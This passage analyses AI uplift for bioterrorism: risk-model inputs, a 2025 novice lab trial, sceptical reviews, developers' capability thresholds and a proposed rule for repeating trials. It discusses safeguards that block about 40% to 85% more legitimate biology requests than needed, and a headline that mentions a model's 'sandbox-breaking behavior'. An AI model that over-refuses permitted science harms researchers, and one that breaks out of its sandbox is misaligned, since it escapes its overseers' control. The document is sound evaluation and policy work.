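The trial result itself accounts for roughly a third of the risk that the scenario adds. If only the STEM graduates' success changes, from 1% to 11%, the risk rises from 0.16% to 0.47%, which is about threefold rather than sevenfold. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that the model would also help biologists and people without degrees, and that more people would try. These assumptions are reasonable, but a trial with STEM graduates can't test them. The better attack plans don't change any number in the table, because he assumes they would roughly offset the lower average ability of the people who now get that far.

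Righetti's estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 0.15% to 12.75% for the yearly risk in the scenario. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their medians for the risk went from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read a draft of his reasoning, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. GovAI's web page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also gives 0.1% and 0.6% as the author's conclusion, with about 10,000 deaths a year, so anyone quoting the model should check which version the numbers come from.

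The figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are also lower than the expected values, because they are medians of simulated results and a few simulations with enormous epidemics pull the mean well above the median. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, Righetti's intervals imply means about four times as high.

### Entering the forecast for 2030

In the 2025 trial, 5.2% of novices with models completed the core laboratory tasks, and the forecasters surveyed afterwards gave a median of 11% for a repeat in 2030. The simplest way to use that forecast is to enter both figures as the STEM graduates' laboratory success and leave everything else at Righetti's baseline. The table below does this and then changes one further input at a time:

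| Case | Yearly risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| 2025, 5.2% succeed | 0.29% |
| 2030, 11% succeed | 0.47% |
| 2030, and biologists' success doubles to 40% | 0.59% |
| 2030, and STEM graduates are twice as likely to try | 0.82% |
| 2030, and STEM graduates are three times as likely to try | 1.16% |
| 2030, and 10% of attacks become epidemics | 0.24% |
| 2030, and 40% of attacks become epidemics | 0.95% |

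Laboratory success slightly more than doubles, but the risk rises by only about 60%. The forecast adds 0.18 percentage points to the risk, while varying the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic across Righetti's range of 10% to 40% changes the risk by 0.71 points. The share of people who try matters about as much. A threefold change in that share is not extreme, since the median superforecaster in the review gave STEM graduates a rate about three times Righetti's. The size of the epidemic has the largest effect on expected deaths, because Righetti's range for it runs from 100,000 to 10 million.

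Evidence about who would try is scarce. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). This is a reason to take trained people seriously as a threat, but we can't estimate a rate from it because it doesn't show how many of the scientists meant harm.

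Entering 5.2% and 11% directly also assumes that the trial's harmless tasks are as hard as a whole project. Righetti estimates that unaided STEM graduates would have a 1% chance of success, whereas 6.6% of the trial's control group succeeded, presumably because the trial was easier. A forecaster therefore has to decide how uplift on the easier task carries over to the harder one. If the control group's success rate stays at 6.6%, the 2030 forecast of 11% is a gain of 4.4 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.67. Adding 4.4 points to the 1% baseline raises the yearly risk by about 0.14 points, while multiplying the baseline by 1.67 raises it by only 0.02 points. Nobody has measured which method is closer to the truth, and the choice changes the estimated increase in risk almost sevenfold.

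A fixed-length trial also doesn't show the effect of people giving up. In the survey that Righetti used for some of his inputs, the median forecast was that about 35% of would-be attackers would keep working for three months and about 5% for a year. A model that shortens the work could therefore help more would-be attackers finish than the trial suggests, because the trial's participants came to scheduled sessions for eight weeks.

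### The sceptical case, and what has changed since 2024

Some researchers doubt that there is enough evidence for a calculation like this. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that it did not support the popular concern about AI and biological weapons.

They found four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack. One had about a dozen students and did not compare the models with the internet. The others were the RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic trials of 2024, none of which reported clearly significant uplift. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, took part in all three.

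Peppin and colleagues also criticised the threat model, the account of how a language model's help would lead to harm. Finding information is an early step, and an attacker still needs skills, materials and a laboratory. The researchers knew of no experiment that linked better information to success at the later steps.

Peppin and colleagues were right that having a good plan on paper does not mean someone can carry out an attack, and the 2025 laboratory trial supported them. Their reading of the evidence, which rested on trials too small to rule out a sizeable effect, has held up less well.

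They made three recommendations, and progress on them has been uneven:

- **Study the whole chain of steps.** Righetti's model does this for one kind of attacker, although several of its inputs are judgements. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access, while his central figure is 89,000.
- **Run better experiments, with clear controls and realistic tasks.** Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was a large improvement.
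- **Pay more attention to AI built for biology.** Progress here looks slowest. The main human trials have used general chatbots.

### The attempt at a common threshold

By July 2026 there was more evidence, but Anterola and colleagues still found too little to set one numerical minimum for all developers. They wanted a threshold that outsiders could check, so that no company could gain an advantage by choosing a looser one. Their formula multiplies the number of attacks attempted each year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the casualties from a successful attack.

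They divide an attack into six stages and multiply the chances of passing each one. When an attacker has several routes through a stage, the chance of passing it is the chance that at least one route works. Two independent routes with chances of 10% and 20%, for example, give a 28% chance. Counting only one route makes an attack look less likely than it is.

The calculation stopped there for lack of data. Existing tests concentrate on the early stages, where information is the main barrier, and there are no agreed AI tests for the stages with the most serious consequences. Anterola and colleagues gave no values for the number of attempts or casualties in the biological case.

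They did propose a minimum for cyberattacks, which would require stronger safeguards once a model completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. Researchers can safely run that whole attack on a test network, but nobody can safely do the same with a biological weapon, so more effort alone may not produce a similar minimum for biological threats.

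Righetti made a numerical estimate from similarly thin evidence, but the two conclusions are compatible. A rough estimate can help one developer compare its options, because the same option may look best even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. A common threshold is used to classify a particular model as above or below it, and an error that large makes the threshold useless.

### How developers act before the evidence is settled

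Without a common number, each developer uses its own wording, and only the lower levels resemble each other:

| Developer | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningfully helps novices create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the full engineering work without people |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons | CB-2: replaces the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons |
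| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | None |

CB-1 and CB-2 roughly correspond to Anthropic's earlier CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. OpenAI's definition uses a comparison with 2021, so a trial whose control group uses current chatbots would measure a much smaller effect than the one OpenAI defines.

OpenAI applied its lower level, High, before it had proof that a model had reached it. Righetti quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology as a precaution, and it did the same with GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. So at the lower level, OpenAI puts safeguards in place when it expects an ability soon. At the upper level, Critical, it instead judges the current model. Anterola and colleagues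 note that OpenAI presented its tests of GPT-5.5 as ruling out Critical.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It has provisionally kept its flagship models at the lower level since Claude Opus 4, although it said of Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes. For CB-2, it compares each new model with the previous one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, it judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it reached the same conclusion because the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several of the weaknesses behind the earlier judgment.

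The newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these are the same model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the card's results from an exercise with expert teams. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

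thezvi agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have changed it. That is a serious gap for forecasting. If the rule were "a feasibility score of 6", for example, outsiders could estimate when a model would reach it. A comparison with the previous model can also miss a gradual rise, because each step may look modest. Neither company appears to publish a numerical forecast of uplift for its next model, so its expectations are visible mainly in the safeguards it applies early.

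### What a trial costs

Laboratory trials could check these judgements, but they are slow to organise, and people who can run them well are harder to find than funding. According to METR, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. Good benchmarks cost a similar amount. METR's account gives estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

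METR proposes a trial about every six months, with benchmarks to cover the releases in between. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial would be fairly cheap. But splitting the same participants among more models would weaken every comparison, and the 2025 trial was already too small to detect a doubling reliably. Another option is a continuous trial, in which organisers keep recruiting people and give them new models as they come out.

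The six-month proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result. Developers can't do this once a model's weights are public, so an open-weight model needs a trial, or at least a careful forecast, before release.

### A rule for testing again

A fixed interval is simple, but a large improvement could arrive a month after a trial ends. A better rule combines elapsed time with evidence about the models, and any one of its triggers is enough. The numbers below are a proposal, since no agreed standard exists, and the last column applies them to the 2025 trial:

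| Trigger | Suggested level | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Six months since the last trial ended | Passed in February 2026 |
| General ability | Five points above the best model in the last trial on Epoch AI's index | Passed in February 2026 by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Biology scores | Eight points higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, under the same conditions | Just passed in April 2026 by a GPT-5.5 checkpoint |
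| Corrected failures | Right answers to at least half the questions behind wrong choices at the step where most people failed | Probably passed |
| Irreversible release | An open-weight model stronger than any model tested | Check before each release |

Five points on Epoch's index corresponds to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. On a 322-question test, eight points is about the smallest difference between two scores that would rarely arise by chance from the choice of questions. Once there are enough trials to fit a surrogate model, it could replace both triggers.

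Corrected failures deserve the most weight because they concern why people failed in the laboratory. The test should use the participants' own wording and include questions the old model got right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several consequential mistakes, which suggests that the trigger has been met, though nobody has published a count against this standard.

When only a score or corrected-failure trigger fires, organisers can start with a short test of the choices novices make at a computer. The laboratory trial should go ahead if novices choose much better with the new model than before, but it can wait for the next trigger if they choose no better. After six months, the trial should go ahead anyway, because a short test can't detect improvements in practical help that nobody thought to look for.

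By this rule, a repeat with novices is overdue. Organisers who already have the 2025 tasks and procedures could plausibly begin in early 2027, and should choose the models as late as they can.

The first trial with experts should not wait for a trigger, because no baseline exists for experts in the laboratory and METR's account recommends piloting such trials now. Later trials with experts need their own trigger, such as a model that overcomes one of the weaknesses Anthropic has treated as disqualifying for CB-2. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 do not seem to have overcome any of them.

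### Missed danger and false alarm

How sensitive the rule should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a missed danger costs M and an unnecessary precaution costs F. Taking the precaution is worthwhile when the probability of danger is higher than:

F / (F + M)

If missing the danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for acting is a probability of about 5%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's precautionary ratings follow this logic, which is also why a lack of definitive evidence is a poor reason to wait.

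The case for running a trial is much stronger than the case against it. Even the smaller estimate for 2030, an added risk of 0.02 percentage points a year, comes to about 500 expected deaths, or $4.5 billion at Righetti's value per life. If a trial had a 1% chance of leading to safeguards that removed a tenth of that risk for one year, it would be worth $4.5 million, more than twice its cost. All of these inputs are uncertain, but a trial would look wasteful only if they were wrong in the same direction.

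Acting on the result can be a much greater burden than running the trial, because safeguards also block legitimate science. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in fields such as virology. If the company was right that the removed blocks weren't needed, most of the model's earlier biology blocks had been false alarms. Fable 5.2 then blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). It still blocks most biology research tasks.

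Repeated trials can produce false alarms. If models had no effect at all, ten trials over five years, each tested at the 5% level, would have a 40% chance of giving at least one significant result. A stricter significance threshold would reduce that chance but miss more real effects. It seems better to respond in stages. After a first positive result, a developer could tighten access for unverified users while organisers repeat the trial with more people, then relax the restrictions if the effect does not appear again.

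That only works if the safeguards already exist. METR points out that they take months to build, and that using them early lets developers find and reduce false positives before a trial makes the safeguards urgent. Developers should start building them when they forecast that a threshold is near, and decide before the trial which result would make them switch the safeguards on.
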